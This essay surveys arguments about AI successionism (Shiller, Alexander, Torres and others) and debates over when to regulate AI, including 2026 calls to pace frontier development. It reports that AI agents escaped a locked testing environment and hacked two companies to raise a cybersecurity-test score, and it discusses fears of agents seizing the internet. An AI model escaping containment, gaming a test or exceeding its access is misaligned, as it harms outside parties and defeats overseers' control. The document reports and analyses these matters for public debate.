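In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collected reactions to that post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to be talking about a successor species. Their reading is reasonable, because Musk had moved from fearing the outcome to predicting it and then to calling it a success. But the post is one sentence long, and Musk doesn't say in it what should happen to people once the superintelligence is on its way.

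### Shiller's argument for replacement

Most of these people rely on some version of the same argument:

1. What makes a life valuable is the mind that lives it, including what that mind can feel, understand and create. Its species doesn't matter.
2. AI minds could have more of these valuable things than human minds have.
3. Preferring humans simply because they are human is therefore a bias, like preferring one's own race.

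This is not a reason to replace people, because the world could contain both human and AI minds. The philosopher Derek Shiller tries to give one in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from a view many people already hold about climate change, that it is wrong to benefit a little now by harming future generations far more.

But climate policy also affects who will be born, because it changes when and with whom people have children. Someone born into a hotter world can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Shiller infers that the duty must be to avoid choosing a worse future over a better one, rather than to avoid harming particular people. If so, the duty should also work in the other direction, giving people a strong moral reason to make the future much better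 when they can do it with a comparatively small sacrifice, even if this means that different beings will exist. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects in the far future, so a rule that counted only the bad effects would forbid nearly all such policies.

Shiller then assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and human bodies need a lot of them. He concludes that once artificial creatures can live much better lives on the same resources, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to those creatures.

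Shiller rules out force and suicide, and suggests that humanity could shrink with each generation. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to below 1,000 in 23 generations, or about 700 years. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he doesn't claim that it is a duty or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

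Shiller also answers several objections. To the objection that struggle and failure give human lives depth, he replies that designers could include as much hardship as is good for their creations, and that evolution is unlikely to have arrived at the ideal amount by luck. Another objection is that we could use medicine to improve people instead of replacing them. Shiller expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing a body that did not evolve to be easy to fix, and adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. To the objection that humans add variety to the world, he replies that designed creatures could vary far more, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. Humanity would then be displaced and its population would collapse, but it would not go extinct.

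Unusually, Shiller invites readers to treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that some assumption must be false because it leads to a conclusion nobody can accept. They could deny that anyone will make artificial minds, or that anyone who did would know it. They could also argue that something in humans is irreplaceable, or deny that people owe much to future generations. Shiller thinks doubt about artificial minds is very reasonable, but warns that a better understanding of the mind might remove that doubt without settling the moral question.

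### Whether anybody would be home

A successor with no conscious experience would have nothing that Shiller values. It could run factories and explore space, but it would feel no joy in doing so. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, a machine built from them would behave like a person, and people would be under strong pressure to believe it had experiences. This argument gives less support to claims that today's AI systems are conscious, because they are not copies of the brain.

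Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing resembling them. Perhaps any system intelligent enough to outcompete people would be conscious, or perhaps only a few ways of processing information produce experience and AI doesn't use them. The astronomer Martin Rees supports AI succession only if the AI is conscious, judging by the title of an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

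A successionist might say that the possible gain justifies the risk. Suppose the successors' future would be worth ten times as much as a human one if they are conscious, and nothing if they are not. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious is above 10 percent. At 15 percent, someone who chose by expected value would accept an 85 percent chance of a universe with no conscious beings.

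The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If people spent another century studying consciousness, the loss would be at most a century of the better future, whereas extinction is permanent. So even someone who accepts the whole argument has a strong reason to delay. That reason is weaker if science cannot answer the question, because people might then wait forever.

Successionists also disagree about what the successors should have more of. Some people propose a formal measure, such as intelligence or a quantity from physics, but *Alignment and succession* argues against maximising any such measure. A reader who commented on it agreed, saying that one should be extremely sceptical of any mathematics that makes a uniform cloud of gas the most valuable thing possible.

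### Whether people would get the successor they wanted

Shiller assumes that designers can choose the traits of artificial creatures and so make them kind and wise. If AI is misaligned, that assumption is false. Competition could also undermine the designers' choices by favouring whichever systems spread fastest.

Alexander tells two stories about AI replacing humanity to show how much depends on this. In the happy one, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They have their own art, politics and philosophical questions, remember their human ancestors fondly, and leave people on Earth or outlive them. In the grim one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it does science only to make more paperclips. Alexander expects something in between.

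He would be readier to accept AI as a successor if it met certain conditions:

- **Consciousness:** the successors have experiences.
- **Individuality:** they are clearly many separate individuals, more like a nation than a hive mind.
- **Curiosity and art:** they care about science, philosophy and music for more than their usefulness.
- **No force:** they do not take humanity's place by violence.

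An AI built to make paperclips would study physics because it is useful for that goal, but it would have no use for music, which Alexander suspects is an accidental by-product of how the human brain developed. He argues that an AI ruthlessly trained for one goal might lose such traits, so a worthy successor will not appear by default. Creating one would take the same work as building an AI that people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate, so a careful successionist and someone who wants AI to remain a tool would agree about much of what to do next.

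They would still disagree about the long-term goal. In an October 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Someone who wants AI to remain a tool could happily accept that ban.

### Favouring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects to AI replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She doesn't try to show that biological humans are objectively more valuable than other minds, which she admits would be hard to justify. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks most people feel the same way about having human descendants, and that successionists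 ask them to give up this preference altogether. She would understand someone who thought human extinction was certain and hoped that AI would at least carry on, but not someone who recommended choosing extinction.

Shiller regards such attachments as a source of the same kind of bias that leads people to favour their own sex or race. The comparison has some force, because people think they should resist other inborn urges, such as the desire for revenge, so an instinct isn't right just because it is natural. But few people think a mother wrongs other children by loving her own more. Favouring one's own becomes wrong when it leads to mistreating others, and an artificial mind that nobody has built yet can't be mistreated.

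The preference also creates a problem within Shiller's argument, because his principle applies only when people alive now would sacrifice comparatively little. If most people care deeply about humanity continuing, giving this up is a large sacrifice, even if the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, as he argues. Shiller would have to show that the benefit to the successors outweighs that sacrifice, or that it shouldn't count.

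Alexander tests the charge of speciesism by imagining an alien fleet that is coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humanity to defeat them. He says it would be very odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The example shows that people may defend themselves against a superior civilisation. It applies less to Shiller's proposal, which involves no invasion.

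Each side also explains why the other holds its view. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread because they relieve the discomfort of working towards humanity's replacement. For example, Faggella has said on Twitter that people are only apes, which would make losing them seem less tragic. Shiller attributes opponents' resistance to attachment. Even if both explanations are correct, they don't show which side is right.

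The economist Robin Hanson argues that values and ways of life change so much over many generations that distant descendants will be alien to people alive today, with or without AI. He thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI only because its values would be strange. A medieval bishop would find much of modern Sweden appalling, but few Swedes think their ancestors should have prevented the changes that produced it.

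Panickssery wouldn't object, however, to even a great deal of change if it were very gradual and each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, much as chimpanzee-like ancestors led to humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The original apes are gone in both cases, but it matters to her whether they have descendants, and Hanson's point about alien values doesn't address that. Successionists would answer, as Moravec did, that cultural descent also counts.

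The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after people now alive have died. His argument gives people who like the idea of mind children, but not of replacement, a reason to create them that does not require humans to disappear.

### Who would have to agree

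Shiller rules out forced replacement, Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Alexander would resist successors who came by force. It is less clear what voluntary replacement would involve. Each couple can decide only about its own children, so if every couple freely had just one child, humanity would shrink towards extinction without anyone having chosen it. Even if a large majority voted for replacement, the minority would not have agreed to it.

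Sutton says succession is inevitable partly because no organisation governs humanity as a whole, but this also means that nobody can guarantee it will be voluntary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

Torres writes that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want AI or any other digital beings to take over, but cites no survey. A US poll provides some evidence. In *Building an unpopular world*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the AI utopias that people in Silicon Valley describe, and found that Americans do not regard them as desirable. A person might reject those utopias because of unemployment or dependence on welfare, so the poll doesn't directly measure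 views on succession, but it does make it hard to claim that the public has already agreed to it.

### Merging with machines

Supporters of merging with AI hope that people will become their own successors. Ray Kurzweil, from whom Joy took the idea, still defends it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to connect their brains directly to computers during the 2030s, so that human and machine intelligence grow together.

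In a 2017 essay quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presented merging with AI as the way to avoid succession. He wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that they could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". The outcome Altman wanted to avoid was the one Musk described as success in 2026. The Nation reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies. More recently, he has written that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

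Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this, and people have not merged with their cars or laptops. A calculator in one's head would be little better than one in the hand. A real merger would rewire so much of the brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still the same person's. Like Hendrycks, he expects any advantage of combining humans and AI to be temporary. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks the same period will have ended for other kinds of work long before surgeons can rewire a brain.

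His comparison with tools is weaker than his point about chess. Many people live with pacemakers and cochlear implants, so they accept machines in their bodies when the benefit is large enough. But the point about chess applies even to people who would gladly merge with machines. Merger might therefore preserve some people, in a changed form, without keeping them in charge.

### Torres's objection to the label

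In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), published a day after Musk's post, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the word "successionism" makes the technology industry look better than it should. Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote in Vox that AI successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it, even if people went extinct. Torres argues that many others in Silicon Valley reject this but still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species. They want to become those posthumans themselves, through enhancement or uploading. A reader who knows only the label might wrongly assume that anyone who opposes AI successionism wants ordinary humans to inherit the future.

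Torres gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famous for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Torres reports that Yudkowsky nevertheless regards digital beings in vast computer simulations as the ideal, and has asked whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep. If this is accurate, someone can fear a particular AI takeover and still hope for a posthuman future, and Torres's distinction is useful.

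Torres argues that most supporters of either version in effect favour extinction. Some of them hold a "coexistence view", on which biological humans live on beside posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. But people maintain parks, keep pets and look after elderly relatives, even when these use more resources than they provide. Even if Torres is right that coexistence would end in extinction, it would be wrong to say that people who want coexistence therefore want extinction.

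Torres quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres also notes that Amodei warned of risks and would probably never say in public that the species should die out. This evidence shows an interest in changing human beings but no wish for them to die out.

The dispute is partly about how to group people. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a set of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and treats the set as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the concept helps reveal the philosophy behind many conversations there, but criticises the grouping. A single label for the whole set can make people who disagree about replacement seem to agree, which is the opposite of how the label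 "successionism" can mislead.

### How many people hold the view

No survey has counted successionists, and the best-known evidence of their numbers comes from Faggella's symposia. About 100 people attended the one in San Francisco, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), which summarised Wired's report. It was held in a $30 million mansion, which suggests that the idea has some wealthy supporters. But attendance doesn't show support, because people also go to such events out of curiosity, to make contacts or to argue.

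Samuel's Vox report, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), opens with a guest of that last kind. At an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, the former congressman Brad Carson exclaimed that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Because guests like him attended, the number of people in the room doesn't measure support for AI as a successor.

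The views of Faggella's podcast guests are equally mixed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith appeared in the series on worthy successors, and The Trajectory describes him as treating AI as a set of tools for thinking more clearly, not as a replacement for humanity. The episode with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is titled *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*.

Interviews with people who build AI suggest that full successionists are a minority among them. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun, a writer, describes a "smaller group" with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to whether humans stay in charge or would even prefer AI. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes talking to an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred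 outcome", though much better than everyone dying. He was resigned to displacement and didn't welcome it, but a count of successionists could easily include him by mistake. Teslo's impression that many people in San Francisco think like him is anecdotal, and she had lived there for only three weeks.

Sun thinks even a small group could matter a great deal. Very few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect decisions that concern everybody. She also doubts that safety policy can advance while prominent figures disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

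## The cases for and against planning for it now

People who want humanity to stay in charge still disagree about when governments should act. Some fear people could lose the power to change course long before AI visibly harms them. Others think AI already harms people in known ways, and that laws written for an imagined future will mostly be bad.

### The closing window

Butler wrote that if people could no longer destroy their machines, their servitude had already begun. People who favor acting early now make a similar argument in earnest. People can correct a mistake about AI only while they understand the systems, can switch them off and can manage without them, and they may lose these abilities while everything seems to be going well. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its power grid. After twenty years without a blackout, the city may employ nobody who can run the grid by hand. If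 the system then begins to serve the wrong purposes, the city will know about the danger but be unable to correct it.

The deadline for policy is when people would lose control, which may be long before AI replaces them. Waiting for proof of harm works only if the proof comes early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose people would lose control in 2045, the first unmistakable harm would appear in 2043, and a law would take five years to draft, pass and enforce. The government would have to start by 2040, three years before it had proof, even if AI would not finish displacing people until 2150.

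The economics blogger Noah Smith compares living with AI that is more intelligent than people to "sleeping next to a tiger" in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026). His pet rabbit once bit his finger by accident, and he needed only a band-aid, but a tiger that made the same mistake would have killed him. People keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. Smith argues that people have never had to apply this rule to intelligence, because nothing on Earth was more intelligent than they were. He thinks that is now ending, and that people will live with the danger for the rest of their lives.

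The comparison to a tiger suggests putting controls on AI while it is still weak enough to contain. But Smith also writes that humanity's destiny is already mostly out of its hands, and if that is true, planning can't achieve much. The argument that the window for action is closing supports acting only after people have learned what to regulate and before they lose the ability to regulate it.

People often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei mentions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. There may therefore be no period when AI's effects are both clear and easy to manage. Late correction is sometimes possible, though. Governments took lead out of petrol decades after the car industry had come to depend on it. But lead could not resist removal, and the officials who banned it did not need it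 to do their jobs. Anyone who thinks it will eventually be impossible to correct course on AI has to show that AI differs from lead in at least one of these ways.

### When the long run is only a few years away

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the link between computing power and capability holds for another year or two. If he is right, AI capable of displacing people could arrive within one presidential term, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. Forecasters' dates vary by decades, so the case for planning now is much stronger on some forecasts than on others.

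Even on the shortest forecasts, the decisions fall within ordinary planning periods, but the consequences might still take a century. Climate policy is similar, since a power station approved this year will affect temperatures long after the minister who approved it has retired.

Amodei also gives a good reason for having waited. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape control, but nobody knew what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law could easily have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

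Amodei now goes much further and wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. Although he supports early action, the laws he wants now address dangers that have begun to appear. He thinks AI may eventually need rules more like those for nuclear materials, but he does not want them yet.

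### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

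The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the tools were for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This is the most modest version of the closing-window argument. It holds that the tools must be ready before anyone knows whether they will be needed, and that little will have been lost by preparing if AI progress turns out to be slow.

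The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the letter from frontier lab employees the most important open letter in years. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

Companies that want to go more slowly still need outside help because of the competition that Hendrycks describes. A company that slows down alone loses business and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two rivals does better by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. A government can solve the problem by requiring both companies to slow down at the same time, but two governments racing each other face the same dilemma.

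In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

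He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
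3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to reveal much about dangerous ones. His case depends on safety research making large gains in a short time, which nobody can guarantee.

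None of these proposals is about the distant future, but if they worked, they would help prevent displacement that starts with AI escaping human control. They would do much less about people voluntarily giving more and more decisions to obedient AI systems, as in the Kaczynski passage that Joy quoted.

### How governments responded

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. China is unlikely to see a slowdown as neutral if it comes with measures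 to keep China behind.

The Trump administration did take smaller steps, arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and producing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading technology companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed both and said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast a company may develop AI.

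In that second essay, published in November, Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced AI generally. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are large. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

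Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. If he is right, a government could enact all five elements and still not know what is happening inside the companies.

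Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to act before 2027. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" left.

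### Handover

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling AI that improves itself without limits or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

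Wang was responding to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang reasons that AI will soon automate AI research because it is less demanding than this problem. But it is harder to check whether a research programme is worth pursuing or a society is well run than to check a mathematical proof, which a computer can do step by step.

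The Free Press Journal also points out that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained that Wang offered no alternative. In a follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that Meta had delayed one of its models for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of to AI that improves itself. These positions are more specific than the first post, but a company can abandon them whenever it likes.

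Ruxandra Teslo describes the attitude Wang was criticising. The laboratory employee who told her that AI would probably rule humanity also said that superintelligence could no longer be stopped. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts anyone could establish this and asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

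Teslo wants people outside the industry to take these ideas seriously and answer them. Her essay also suggests how the opportunity to act might be lost without any technical event. Engineers who think nobody can stop superintelligence have little reason to try, so their fatalism could help make the prediction true.

### AlgorithmWatch and the harms that already exist

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch also rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, but draws a different conclusion. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that once people treat superintelligence as destiny, they stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align the AI that is coming.

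Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but want policy to start with rights, democratic control and the effects AI already has. AlgorithmWatch has investigated discrimination by algorithms, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the spread of data centres. Before regional elections in Germany, it found that AI companies' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. Problems like these have identifiable victims, and a regulator can find out within a year or two whether a rule has helped, which would be impossible for a law meant to stop AI from replacing humanity in 2200.

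Loi and colleagues also object to numerical estimates of extinction risk. A casino can work out the odds of roulette from repeated spins, but there is no similar record of civilisations building superintelligence, so the estimates are personal judgements. This is a good reason not to treat them as precise, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because governments try to prevent nuclear war without having a series of past nuclear wars to learn from.

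Some of those who want to plan now multiply a small probability by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Loi and colleagues object that the rights of people alive today can never outweigh such numbers. Their objection doesn't apply to everyone who wants to plan now, because if people could lose control of AI within ten years, most of those affected are already alive.

Loi and colleagues think longtermists neglect the danger that human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate and leave people unable to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that research would have to test whether longtermists really underrate such risks. Their scenario is as speculative as the ones they criticise, but it gives people who fear replacement a reason to care about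 courts and elections now, since a government that nobody can hold to account is unlikely to protect people from AI.

### Company interests and the word "superhuman"

Loi and colleagues think talk of superintelligence suits AI companies. If AI remains controllable, their profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Worrying about extinction therefore costs them little in the near term, whereas rules on discrimination or energy use would cost them money now. They also describe how people who worry about such risks gained influence in Washington. A fellowship funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the adviser had access to an influential senator, but not that the adviser changed any law.

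Some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Warning that a product might take over the internet does advertise its power, but the warning can still be true, so it is more useful to look at what a company asks for. Amodei wants a regulator that could block Anthropic's own models, and he opposes shielding companies from liability simply because they complied with AI legislation. Both positions would expose Anthropic to real costs, although a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small competitor.

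The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling AI "superhuman" encourages people to undervalue their own agency, whether the speaker is enthusiastic about AI or terrified of it. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster, but she agreed with him that governments urgently needed to control unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence.

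Her objection is stronger against successionism than against planning. An AI that is "dark inside", as she puts it, would be a poor successor to humanity but could still take over people's decisions. Her concern about human agency also supports planning, because people who believe that machines are better than they are at everything that matters will probably hand over decisions sooner.

### Long chains of speculation

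A law based on a detailed story about the future is likely to fail because every step has to come true. If a story has six steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26.

The story sounds convincing because each step is probable, but the whole story is almost three times as likely to be false as true. A government that based its rules on it would probably regulate the wrong thing.

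The calculation also has a weakness, because several routes may lead to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 26 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 60 percent. The better response to uncertainty is therefore to choose measures that would help on many routes. Incident reporting is useful whether the harm comes from a misaligned agent, a careless company or a criminal. A rule designed for one imagined system, such as a limit on a particular training method, could become obsolete before it takes effect.

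### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that there will be time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can advance very fast while changes in how people work take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Hospitals and airlines are likely to change even more slowly, because their mistakes can kill people.

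Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, since an AI system may be able to do a job without having permission to do it. They expect much future work to consist of supervising AI. They recommend making societies more resilient to many kinds of shock. They are wary of restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, since this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

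*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls views of this general type the "replacement doctrine". Replacement here means automating tasks while people still own things and make decisions. Readers who see the phrase elsewhere could easily take it for the opposite view.

Some evidence from 2026 makes slow adoption less reassuring. Smith cites a Spotify co-head's statement that the company's best developers no longer write code, though AI spreads most easily in software companies. The attack on Hugging Face is more troubling because the agents were still in a test at OpenAI, so they could do damage elsewhere without any hospital or factory adopting them. Slow adoption gives society time to deal with job losses but little protection against systems that act from inside an AI developer's own computers.

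Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. In November 2025, they published a list of points on which they agreed with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if a very strong form of AGI arrived soon. They also agreed that people should not yet put AI in charge of critical systems, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need more expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.

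### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They studied 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain across three online experiments. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

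The catastrophic headlines increased participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, contrary to what the critics would expect. Participants in general were also much more worried about present harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can hold both worries at once, but they do not show that institutions can, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. To find out whether this reduced funding for work on present harms, researchers would have to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. To find out whether legislatures neglected present harms, they would have to compare the time spent on both kinds of risk before and after extinction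 became a prominent topic. Concern about extinction could reduce or increase attention to present harms, since a frightening story about AI might persuade a legislature to take up the subject for the first time.

### What people disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast to locate the disagreement more precisely. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises. For existential risk, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

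Koçak and colleagues looked for root disagreements, those that don't follow from another disagreement. If people disagreed equally often about every type of claim, the two columns below would match.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

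Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be controlled. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control is impossible, and replies that humanity would get no second attempt after an existential disaster.

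Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, so the method seems reasonably reliable. But guests on a technology podcast are an unusual group, and the comparison was about how dangerous AI is, not what governments should do first. Values probably matter more in the policy dispute. For instance, Loi and colleagues hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, a position that doesn't depend on any forecast.

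Koçak and colleagues point out that disagreements about forecasts can shrink as evidence accumulates. This is encouraging for most subjects, but much less so for someone who accepts the closing-window argument, because the evidence that settles the question may arrive too late to act on.

### Planning within a technological horizon

Under one proposal from the philosophy of technology, governments would look ahead by considering only AI systems that are plausible extensions of existing ones, operating in institutions much like today's. The limit of what people can reasonably foresee in this way is the *technological horizon*. Within it, planners would ask which dangers and opportunities a particular ability would create, without having to estimate how likely that ability was or predict the whole future.

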